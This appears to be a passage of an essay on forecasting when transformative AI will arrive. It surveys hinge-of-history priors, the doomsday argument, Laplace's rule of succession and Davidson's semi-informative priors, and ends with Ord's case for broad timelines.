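These arguments count against the combined claim that AI will arrive soon and that it will let whoever controls it fix the values of civilisation permanently. Someone persuaded by MacAskill could equally doubt either part of that claim, so the arguments are not directly about when AI will arrive.

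### Firsts and mosts

In the comments under MacAskill's post, Toby Ord replied that the argument depended mostly on its uniform prior, which was the wrong choice. He argued that when the possible dates extend indefinitely into the future, the probability should fall for later dates instead of staying level up to an arbitrary end point. Early dates are also favoured for a causal reason, because if humanity dies out or locks in its values in one century, it cannot do so for the first time in a later one.

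Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event a chance of 1/(n + 2) after n trials without it. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a pivotal event in the next century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers to count people instead of centuries. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about 1 in 20. He favors a variant of the rule that halves both figures, which lowers the second to 2.5%. That is still thousands of times MacAskill's prior, and ordinary evidence could raise it above 10%.

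MacAskill objected that the same rule would give the first person who ever lived a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if that person knew that billions would follow. If only three people ever lived, their chances of being the most influential would add up to three quarters, although one of them has to be. The answer also changes with the starting date, which could be the first humans, the first cities or the first computers. Ord accepted that the rule does not suit strength or beauty, and said he would use it only where the future population is radically uncertain or where an early event rules out later ones. He also admitted that, under his prior, the event should have been expected to happen already. Counted in centuries, the prior gave only a 1 in 2,001 chance that it would not have happened by now.

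Much of the disagreement between Ord and MacAskill arises because they were assigning probabilities to different things, as MacAskill noticed. Ord was asking whether a pivotal event will happen this century, while MacAskill was asking whether this century is the most influential. A commenter illustrated the difference by comparing the first year in which anyone is named Steve with the year that has the most Steves. The first Steve tends to appear early, but the year with the most Steves could come at almost any time.

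Because the arrival of transformative AI is a first-time event, a forecaster estimating its date should prefer a prior that declines over time, as Ord's does, to one that gives every future century equal probability. Choosing the prior's exact shape is harder. Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill's kind of prior would have made it almost incredible for humanity to reach the Moon so early in its history. The commenter with the Steve example replied that priors like Ord's would have made it surprising for humanity to take so long.

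### Assuming a vast future

*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020), a working paper that became a book chapter, restates the claim in terms of people. On this version, hardly anyone, past or future, has more influence than we do, and the total number of people will be "truly astronomical". If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If a hundred trillion are still to come, the chance is one in a hundred million.

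He also makes an argument that does not depend on priors. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and thought slavery natural, and would have done better to pass money on to us than to try to improve the distant future. Knowledge has kept growing since, so our successors will probably use resources better than we can. This may well be right about philanthropy, but it does not help us estimate when transformative AI will arrive.

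MacAskill considers rapid growth the best argument against his own view. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth like today's can only last a short time. Critical technologies are also more likely to appear when people are inventing things quickly. Someone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in such a period of growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around us. Spread evenly, that is still only 0.1% per century, but there is no reason to spread it evenly if inventions cluster where growth is fastest. On this point, MacAskill's argument is close to Alexander's.

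Andreas Mogensen, of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, argues in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) that the tiny prior comes from how MacAskill words the hypothesis. People who call this a decisive time usually mean that humanity might not survive it, but MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives and spreads to the stars. Without that assumption, the forecaster has to consider futures of different sizes. If N is the number of people still to come, in millions, the chance of being in the top million is 1/N for each possible N, and the prior is the average of these chances. This can be far larger than one divided by the average of N, because short futures contribute most to the average of 1/N, while long futures contribute most to the average of N.

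If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, that possibility alone contributes 10% of 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior. This is thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion. The prior also depends on MacAskill's choice to ask about a million people. If he asked instead whether the present *generation* is more influential than any still to come, a 10% chance of being the last would put the prior at 10% or more, since the last generation has no successors.

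Another difficulty with treating ourselves as a random draw from a trillion trillion people is that we know roughly where we are in the sequence. If the future is that large, we come extremely early, but we don't know whether influence is concentrated among early people. MacAskill agrees that early people have some advantage, but thinks it should be treated as evidence rather than as part of the prior.

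### The doomsday argument

Knowing that we come early also leads to a famous argument by the astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie. It starts from a person's birth rank, their place in the order of all human births. Estimates of how many people have been born so far range from about 60 billion to somewhat over 100 billion.

Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* compares two futures. In one, humanity dies out within a century, after 200 billion people have lived. In the other, it colonises the galaxy, and 200 trillion people live. Suppose the two are equally likely at first, and you are about the 100 billionth person born. If you reason as though you were a random pick from everyone who ever lives, the chance of having exactly that birth rank is 1 in 200 billion in the small future and 1 in 200 trillion in the large one. Your rank is 1,000 times more probable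 if the future is small, so the odds of early extinction rise from even to 1,000 to 1, and its probability rises from 50% to 99.9%. Someone who began with a 5% probability of early extinction would end up at 98%.

The rule behind this step is the self-sampling assumption: reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers who actually exist. A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, adds that the fact that you exist at all is evidence for a larger population, in proportion to its size. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, shows that this exactly cancels the argument:

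| What you take into account | Odds, 200 billion to 200 trillion | Probability of the smaller total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither your existence nor your rank | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Your rank, under self-sampling alone | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Your existence, under self-indication | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Your existence and your rank, under self-indication | 1 to 1 | 50% |

On the second rule, the probability of extinction is whatever a study of wars, asteroids and pandemics had made it.

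Alexander mentioned the doomsday argument but was unsure how to use it to get a probability for a single lifetime. Gott's rule gives one if we count births instead of years. With about 100 billion births so far and some 13 billion in the next hundred years, the chance that the last human birth comes within that time is 13/113, or a little over 11%. But this calculation relies on Gott's assumption that nobody has any idea of the time scale, which Caves rejected.

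### Ten rooms or a thousand

Olum explains the choice between the rules with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Self-sampling gives heads a probability of 99%, because someone in a group of a thousand would probably be in a higher-numbered room. Self-indication gives 50%, because each outcome puts ten people in your position.

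Olum compares two ways an experimenter could run this with volunteers. Everyone agrees that the answer is 50% if she draws her subjects at random from a large pool, and 99% if she guarantees you a place whichever way the coin lands. So the doomsday argument treats each of us as though we had a guaranteed place in the universe. That is hard to accept, partly because the experimenter could not have guaranteed all thousand people a place among ten.

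Each rule also has a paradox that its defenders must accept. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, raises those facing self-sampling. Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. They resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If no deer came, Adam would be one of the first two people out of billions, an extraordinary coincidence, so under self-sampling he should expect the deer. In Olum's version, a star has a 90% chance of exploding and damaging the Earth, and humanity makes a binding plan to colonise space if and only if it explodes. If colonisation would multiply the total population by a thousand, the same reasoning cuts the chance of an explosion from 90% to about 1%, even if the star has already exploded and its light has yet to reach us.

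The paradox raised against self-indication is Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed their theories of the universe to two that fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. As they prepare an inexpensive experiment to decide between the theories, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more probable.

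Olum largely sides with the philosopher, though he suggests that theories might deserve less initial credence the more observers they require, which would offset self-indication's preference for such theories. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* goes further and argues that every rival rule leads to the doomsday argument and to stranger conclusions. Self-indication looks like the better choice here, since it leaves forecasts about the next century to depend on evidence about that century. There is still reason for misgivings about applying it, because it can also settle questions in physics without experiments.

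### Who counts as an observer

Self-sampling also needs a reference class, the set of observers from which you imagine yourself to be drawn at random. Suppose God flips a fair coin and creates ten humans on heads, or the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees on tails. You are one of the humans. Self-sampling gives heads a 99% probability if chimpanzees belong to the class and 50% if they do not. Olum finds it absurd that the answer should depend on the intellectual capacities of chimpanzees when you already know you are not one. Self-indication gives heads a 50% probability whether or not the class includes chimpanzees.

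The doomsday argument has the same problem, because it is unclear whether Neanderthals count as human, or whether our descendants in a million years would if they were very different from us. If those descendants are outside the reference class, an early end to "people like us" could mean that something replaced or transformed us, which need not be a catastrophe. *Reference Classes in the Doomsday Argument* quotes Bostrom's admission that the problem "is still unsolved" and is serious for anyone who accepts the argument.

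Mogensen gives the objection less weight, because all reasoning from frequencies requires choosing a class. An insurer, for example, has to decide whether to group a driver with other 40-year-olds or with other owners of red cars. That is true, but the insurer can check which grouping better predicts accidents. We can't do the same for groupings of observers and the length of human history, because there is only one such history and it is not over.

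### The same premise, opposite conclusions

DeBoer and MacAskill argue that nothing decisive is likely to happen in our time, because we are probably typical and the future is probably long. Carter and Leslie also assume that we are typical, but conclude that the future is short. The two conclusions are nearly opposite, since the end of humanity would be about as decisive as an event can be.

In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) turns the first argument into the second. Suppose that 10 billion people live through a uniquely dangerous period, and that nobody after them has as much influence over the future. Those 10 billion make up 10% of everyone if 100 billion people ever live, but only 0.01% if 100 trillion do. If we are unlikely to be among the most important people in history but still find ourselves in the dangerous period, self-sampling favours the smaller total by a factor of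 1,000. So someone who is more reluctant to believe that we are special should treat the apparent dangers of our time as stronger evidence that the end is near.

Mogensen maintains that self-indication cannot also cancel this shift without double counting, because it has already cancelled the evidence from our location alone. This is doubtful, because the dangerous period contains the same 10 billion people whichever total population is correct. A forecaster who weights each future by its population and then keeps only the people in our position therefore returns to the original odds.

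Mogensen suggests that those who accept the argument could conclude that we have almost no power over the long-run future, so we are not especially important even if the period is dangerous. He leans towards this answer. It would not change the probability of transformative AI in our lifetimes, since a machine can change the world whether or not any particular person could have influenced the outcome.

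## Counting each year of research as a failed attempt

Arguments from our place in history take little account of past attempts to build transformative AI. Researchers have worked on AI since 1956, and they might have succeeded in any of those years. In the early 19th century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much a run of failures should lower the chance of success at the next attempt. Forecasters still use his rule to make a first estimate of the probability of events that have never happened, such as a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO.

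### Laplace's rule

Ord explains Lindy's law using Laplace's example of an urn containing black and white balls in unknown proportions. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. If the first n balls are all white, how likely is the next one to be black? For AI, each draw represents a year of research and a black ball represents success.

Let p be the chance of success in any one year. Laplace assumed that p never changes, that nobody knows its value, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first draw. This applies the principle of indifference to the success rate instead of the date. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of p gives

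∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same calculation, the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next trial fails once n have failed, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). So the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives the same result as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then taking the share of all trials that succeeded.

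After 70 failed years, the rule gives transformative AI a 1/72 chance of arriving in the next year, or about 1.4%. The chance that all of the next ten years fail is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81 ≈ 88%

so the chance of success within ten years is about 12%. Gott's rule gives 12.5%. Laplace's rule also gives even odds that the wait will last at least another 71 years.

These figures assume that all 70 years were failures. Few people would dispute that for transformative AI, but someone who thinks AGI has already arrived can't use the same count for AGI.

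The uniform prior on p is harder to defend. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that this prior makes a success rate between 0 and 0.0001 as likely as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Many processes succeed so rarely that their rates fall in the first range, but there is seldom reason to expect a rate in the second.

### Why an unknown hazard seems to fall

Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success falls from 50% in the first year to 1.4% in the 71st, even though Laplace assumed that the true chance never changes. Ord explains why with a continuous version of the urn. Suppose the hazard rate is a constant k, and every value of k from 0 to some maximum K is equally likely. If we knew k, the survival function would be e^(−kt). Averaging over all values of k gives

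S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

After a long wait, e^(−Kt) is close to zero, so S(t) is close to 1/(Kt). The overall hazard is then close to 1/t, which is Lindy's law and does not depend on K. If K is 20% a year, the overall hazard starts at 10% a year and falls to 6.9% after ten years without success, 3.3% after thirty and 1.4% after seventy.

The hazard falls because each year without success shifts the forecaster's belief towards lower values of k. Ord compares this to watching an atom of an unknown radioactive isotope. The longer the atom goes without decaying, the more evidence an observer has that it was stable all along, even though its stability has not changed. Similarly, the drop from 50% to 1.4% does not imply that AI research is slowing down or that the remaining problems have become harder.

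The true hazard can rise while the overall hazard falls. If the true hazard grows in proportion to the time elapsed, and only its scale is unknown, the overall hazard after a long wait of t years is about 2/t. After 70 years that is 2.9% a year, and the chance of success within the next ten years is 23%.

But the overall hazard does not keep falling if the true hazard grows exponentially. Ord suggests this is why Lindy's law fails for people, whose risk of dying rises exponentially in old age. AI research may be similar. If the yearly chance of success is proportional to the number of researchers, and that number doubles every ten years, the overall hazard settles at about 7% a year. Someone who accepts these assumptions should not apply Laplace's rule to calendar years.

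Lindy's law also fails in the long run if a forecaster is certain that the hazard is above some minimum. A forecaster who is sure that AI research has at least a 2% chance of success each year can't arrive at an overall hazard of 1.4%, however long the wait. A forecaster who accepts 1.4% must think the true hazard could be very low.

### Years, months and earthquakes

Laplace's rule doesn't specify how long a trial should last, and the choice makes a large difference in the early years. The table shows the chance the rule gives of AGI within the next ten years, both at the start of AI research and after 70 years without AGI.

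| Length of one trial | Chance within ten years, from 1956 | Chance within ten years, after 70 failed years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 50% | 11% |
| Two years | 83% | 12% |
| One year | 91% | 12% |
| One month | 99% | 12% |

The figures in the last column are close, but Davidson says they agree only once so much time has passed that the rule would strongly have predicted success already. He makes this point in *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a discussion of his 2021 report, in reply to someone who took the agreement to mean that the length of a trial no longer matters. Under the rule, 70 years without success had only a 1 in 71 chance with yearly trials and a 1 in 841 chance with monthly trials.

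*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with two seismologists who have monitored a region for ten years without an earthquake. Ada treats the decade as one failed trial and gives a two-thirds chance that the next decade will be quiet too. Byron treats each year as a failed trial and gets 11/21, or 52%. Their answers differ because they started from different priors. Before the observations, Ada's method gave a quiet decade a 50% chance and Byron's gave it 9%.

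Sevilla and Erdil look for a prior that doesn't depend on the unit of time. Like Jaynes, they arrive at one proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the average number of events per year. If S events have occurred in T years, the chance of none in the next t years is then

(1 + t/T)^(−S)

If no event has happened yet, S is zero and the formula gives a 100% chance that none will happen in any future period, which is absurd. They therefore add one imaginary success, so the chance of no event becomes

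1/(1 + t/T) = T/(T + t)

Applying the ordinary rule to ever shorter trials gives the same answer, as does a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a method that gives simpler computer programs higher prior probability. For AI, with T equal to 70 and t equal to 10, the chance of success is 12.5%, the same as under Gott's rule.

This version gives Ada and Byron the same answer, but it is just as overconfident early on. One year into AI research, it would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving in the next ten years. At the start, it would have made immediate success certain. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the observation period is much shorter than the forecast period, or when there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

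The choice of prior matters less as successes accumulate. For large earthquakes in Chile, the new rule gives a 62% chance of another by 2030 if the forecaster knows only the last three, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. With all fourteen earthquakes on record, the new rule gives 56% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives about 60%. The choice matters most when there are no successes on record, as with transformative AI.

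### A lower chance at the start

Davidson argues that the problems with Laplace's rule come mainly from the 50% chance it gives the first trial, regardless of how long the trial lasts. In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, he points out that the rule would have given the Gherkin, a London skyscraper finished in 2003, a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year. It would also have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in 1950, just after the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power. The rule does not account for the strong reasons people had to think both events much less likely.

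Large research projects also rarely succeed in their first year. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability based on other technologies. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, because it uses some knowledge of how research usually goes but nothing about how AI works. A forecaster has to choose four inputs:

- the first-trial probability;
- the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate;
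- the starting date;
- the definition of a trial.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there is one virtual success, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. For the next m trials, the fractions cancel as before, and the chance of at least one success is

m / (N − 1 + n + m)

Davidson's preferred first-trial probability is 1/300 a year. Counting 65 failed years from 1956 to 2020, the chance of AGI in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is

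16 / (299 + 65 + 16) ≈ 4%

Laplace's rule gives 20% over the same period. The 4% is easy to confuse with the first-trial probability. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated summary by the research institute Epoch AI, gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, about twelve times the actual figure.

In this calculation, 65 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/365, a drop of less than a fifth, because the starting estimate already implied a long wait. Under Laplace's rule, which starts at 1/2, the same 65 years lower it to 1/67.

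This weakens the common sceptical argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried and failed to build it for decades. Davidson concludes that a forecast below about 5% by 2036 would have to come mainly from a belief, held before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. For example, Bouchard's 0.1% chance of AGI by 2032 would require a first-trial probability of about 1 in 7,000, or a 1.4% chance that a century of research would succeed. The record of failure cannot support that figure by itself, though Bouchard relies on other evidence.

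### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson chose the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with four reference classes. He thinks the most informative class is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists eleven successes from fields such as physics, medicine and transport, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failed projects, he also makes a conservative estimate that allows for them. He estimates a 25% chance of success in a century of effort, which implies a first-trial probability of about 1/300. A more optimistic reading, a 50% chance within fifty years, implies 1/50. He thinks it would be hard to justify less than a 3% chance in a century, and a chance that high requires a first-trial probability of more than 1/3,000.

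He also considers the transformative technologies that people were trying to build in 2020. If the same method implied that several would arrive every decade, it would clearly be too optimistic. He assumes there are ten such technologies and that the expected number to arrive in ten years is below 0.5, which suggests a first-trial probability below 1/100.

The third class is developments that have already transformed work and society. Davidson counts two and assumes that the chance of another in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI is only one possible development of this kind, so its chance should be lower. He sets the upper limit at 1/130.

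Finally, he uses data on notable mathematical conjectures. The research project AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. This is the best data he has, but he gives it the least weight because proving a conjecture may have little in common with building AGI.

| Basis for the estimate | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
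|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies, lower limit | above 1/3,000 | above 0.5% |
| Ambitious technologies, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 4% |
| Ambitious technologies, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% |
| Transformative technologies people were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 6% |

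Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 without a formula for combining these figures. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says that others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His estimates no longer depend on the length of a trial. A 25% chance in the first century means a chance of about 1/300 in the first year and about a twelfth of that in the first month, so counting in years or months gives the same forecast.

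### How quickly to learn, and from when

The number of virtual successes, v, represents how sure the forecaster was of the first-trial probability. The chance of success in the next trial after n failures is

1 / (N + n/v)

A forecaster who had seen many very similar projects would use a high v, because another failure should hardly change their estimate. One who thought AGI would be either very easy or nearly impossible would use a low v, because early failures would quickly rule out "very easy".

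Davidson suggests choosing v by asking which updates look reasonable. The table starts from a yearly chance of 1/100:

| Virtual successes | After 50 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1,100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

He finds the update in the top row much too large, because fifty years of failure are not very surprising if the yearly chance is 1%. He finds the update in the bottom row too small, given how little anyone knew in advance about how hard AGI would be. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

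Davidson notes that some well-known priors belong to the same family. The Jeffreys prior has half a virtual success and half a virtual failure. The Haldane prior, which Jaynes derived for the chemist with an unknown compound, has no virtual successes or failures.

Sevilla and Erdil would like a more rigorous argument for the number of virtual successes, although the choice makes little difference here. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, reducing that number from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

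Reasonable changes to the starting date also make little difference. With the same first-trial probability, starting in 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, gives a 4.1% chance by 2036. Starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, gives 4.8%. The date matters more when the forecaster starts with a more optimistic first-trial probability. At 1/50, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the forecast from 12% to 19%, because it removes 44 failures that would have lowered it.

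Counting from a very early date gives a tiny probability if a year in the Bronze Age is treated as no less likely to produce AGI than a year in the 20th century. On that assumption, a sceptic could say that people have been trying to automate work since 5000 BC, which would reduce the forecast to 0.2%. Davidson instead tried weighting each year by world population, by economic growth, or by technological progress, which he measured by growth in French income per person. The thousands of years before 1956 then count as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the forecast is about 3%.

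### Counting researchers and computing power

Davidson also counts research instead of years, defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. He uses percentages because nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the research required, and because ideas may become harder to find as a field advances.

Counting each researcher-year as a separate trial would confine the forecast to a surprisingly narrow range of dates. With one virtual success, half of the initial probability lies between a third and three times the median amount of research. A field whose total research doubles every five years would cross that range in about 16 years. If each trial is instead a fixed percentage increase in total research, steady exponential growth gives the same number of trials every year, which allows for a much wider range of dates.

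To set the first-trial probability for researcher-years, Davidson asks how fast an ordinary field grows. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by an average of 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. If AI research had grown at that rate, he would keep the 4% from calendar years. But the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by about 11% a year over the previous two decades. At that rate, each year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in an ordinary field. The 65 failed years then count as about 161, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40:

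40 / (299 + 161 + 40) = 8%

Faster growth raises the forecast even though it adds past failures as well as future attempts, because the past failures have little effect when the first-trial probability is this low. Estimates of the growth rate in Davidson's sources range from 3% to 21% a year. The low end would reduce the 8% forecast to 3%, and the high end would raise it to 11%.

He also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. He estimated that this amount grew by nearly 18 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between 1956 and 2020, when OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 for about $4.6 million. He expected the price of computing to fall by two orders of magnitude by 2036. If the largest project then cost $100 million, the amount of computing power used would have grown by a little over three orders of magnitude since 2020,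 and if it cost $100 billion, by more than six.

The forecaster also has to decide how many doublings of computing power count as much as one doubling of research. Over seven years, better methods cut the computing power needed to match a given result on ImageNet, an image recognition test, by a factor of 44, which is equivalent to about five and a half doublings of computing power. Total AI research roughly doubled in that period, so Davidson treated five doublings of computing power as equal to one doubling of research. On that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 7% with the cheaper project and 13% with the more expensive one.

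Other versions used rough estimates of the computation in a human brain from birth to age 30, or in the nervous systems of all animals over evolution. Some also began counting only when the largest projects had used enough computing power to run a brain for two weeks, so they included very few failures. Averaging four versions gave 15%. Davidson admits these comparisons with biology are speculative. They also depart from his plan to ignore how AI works, since a forecaster who counts computing power must believe it drives progress.

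### Weighing several models

With a central first-trial probability, the three definitions give a 4%, 8% and 15% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson gives each model an initial weight and then adjusts the weights according to how well each model fits the failure to build AGI by 2020.

Suppose a forecaster counts each calendar year as a trial and gives equal weight to three models, with first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. The chances of 64 failures under these models are about 12%, 61% and 94%. By 2020 the models' weights should therefore be 7%, 36% and 56%. This lowers the forecast for 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%, mainly because the most optimistic model has lost most of its weight.

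A forecaster can include the hypothesis that AGI is impossible as another model in the mixture, and its weight grows with every year that research fails to produce AGI. If it starts at 20% and the alternative is Davidson's preferred first-trial probability of 1/300, its weight rises only to 23% by 2020. In the discussion of his report, Davidson points out that if the alternative is Laplace's rule, the weight rises above 90%, because Laplace's rule made such a long wait very unlikely. The chance of AGI by 2036 then falls below 2%, compared with 6.3% for a first-trial probability of 1/100. So a forecaster who gives some weight to impossibility can end up with a higher forecast by starting from a less optimistic rule.

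His three overall estimates use these inputs:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late starting date | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
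| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

According to Epoch AI, the central estimate puts the chance of AGI at 10% by about 2044 and does not reach 50% until after 2100. The 8% is close to the 10% that Karnofsky proposed in 2016 for transformative AI within twenty years. But Davidson set the weights by intuition, and the 8% is twice the figure from counting calendar years alone. Much of the difference comes from his assumption that research and computing power would keep growing quickly.

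### Critics and replies

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objects that AI research had no clear first trial, and that its chance of success would have no bearing on later trials anyway, and calls the resulting prior "useless". Davidson can answer the first objection. His model is equivalent to a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will require, so a forecaster could start from a 25% chance of success in the first century and never mention a first trial. The second objection is stronger, because we can infer little about the chance of building AGI in 2036 from the chance in 1957. Davidson's model links the two only because he assumes that the underlying chance is constant.

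A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* also objects to assuming a constant chance of success, because each year's research builds on earlier work and the chance should rise over time. Davidson agrees that a constant chance is unrealistic and tests alternatives. In one, AGI requires several separate achievements, such as automating driving, teaching and consulting, so success is very unlikely in the early years and becomes more likely later. He keeps the chance of success in the first century at 25%, and the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% if AGI requires two achievements and to 6.9% if it requires a hundred.

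He also tries a variant in which researchers must complete the steps in order. After about fifty years, its yearly chance of success is within a factor of two of the original model's. The results are similar because none of these models specifies how many steps remain in 2020, which could be one or ninety. Someone who knows that several hard steps remain would forecast a lower chance of success, but that knowledge would have to come from studying AI.

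An academic reviewer thought Davidson still gave too little attention to change over time. The reviewer argued that a forecaster would have to recalculate the inputs after each breakthrough, and that a government hostile to AI or a war over it could change the odds altogether. The reviewer also objected to reducing several models to a single probability, since this hides how little confidence anyone has in the result. Davidson replied that his report probably leaves out factors nobody has thought of, and that readers should treat it as one perspective among several.

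A different objection to the reference classes is that another forecaster could choose other comparisons and get a different answer. Davidson accepts this and says reviewers suggested alternatives. In the discussion of his report, he also concedes that knowing AGI had not arrived may have influenced his choice of range. If it did, he counted the failures twice, once when choosing the first-trial probability and again when updating it, and his forecast is too low. The defender of Laplace's rule in that discussion pointed out that the researchers who founded the field in 1956 were very optimistic. Davidson agrees that their optimism is some reason for a higher first-trial probability, but not for one as high as 50%.

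The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the report before publication. His *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) begins by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout. The implied criticism is fair, since the forecast depends on growth in French incomes, counts of AI papers and the cost of computing in 2036. Davidson reduces the problem by publishing his inputs and a tool for changing them.

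Davidson's framework also leaves out what AI systems can do, which he admits is the most important evidence for some people. A field whose systems improve every month gets the same forecast as one that has produced nothing, if both have had the same time, research and computing power. He recommends using the framework only when evidence from what systems can do is weak.

In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. He calculated that someone who could rule out AGI before 2025 should lower their estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. With his preferred first-trial probability, this change is much larger than those from halving the virtual successes or moving the starting date to 1945 or 2000. Evidence of rapid progress could raise the forecast by at least as much.

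## Giving a range of probabilities instead of one

One reviewer of Davidson's report complained that a single probability hides how little confidence anyone has in it. Forecasters who share this worry tend to say that they are "very uncertain", which can mean two things. Some have one probability distribution that covers a very wide range of dates, so they can still give a single probability that transformative AI will arrive by 2040. Others think the evidence does not support any one distribution, so they would give a range for 2040, such as 10% to 60%, or decline to answer.

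### One broad distribution

Toby Ord argues for a single broad distribution in *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay from March 2026. His median date for transformative AI is 2038. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves a 10% chance of arrival before about 2029 and a 10% chance of arrival after about 2126. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

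His main reason is that well-informed people still disagree. They come from different fields, and nobody is in a good position to judge all their evidence and rules of thumb. A forecaster who settles on a narrow range has to assume that the people who disagree are very unlikely to understand the question better. Many of the experts also hold broad distributions. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI early, has an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050.

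Some of the disagreement may not be real. If one person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years and another says it will more likely take ten or twenty, both are right under Ord's distribution. He thinks naming a single year makes such confusion worse, because almost everyone would take "four years" to mean "between three and five" and would dismiss the forecaster if nothing had happened by then.

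The argument from disagreement depends on who counts as an expert and on whether the experts are all forecasting the same event. Including more sceptics will produce later dates. Disagreement is still a good argument against a narrow range, because no plausible group of experts would produce one.

A broad distribution can contain quite definite opinions. Ord puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five. Together with his median and interval, this implies a hazard rate of about 3.5% a year until 2029, about 6% a year until 2038, and less than 2% a year on average over the following nine decades. His hazard rate rises before it falls, whereas Gott's and Laplace's rules give one that only falls. This pattern fits what he told Wiblin (2026) in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that the field may need new ideas if scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by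 the early or mid-2030s. His forecast draws on a view of how AI research works, so it is not a prior from ignorance.

### Planning for both early and late arrival

Ord warns that politicians may take "we don't know" as permission to assume whichever date suits them. This is close to the safe uncertainty fallacy. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. In the interview with Wiblin, he adds that the town should start on both an evacuation plan, in case the eruption is a year away, and earthworks to divert the lava, which there would be time to build if it is ten years away.

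He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up. He expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive, when only crude responses will still be possible.

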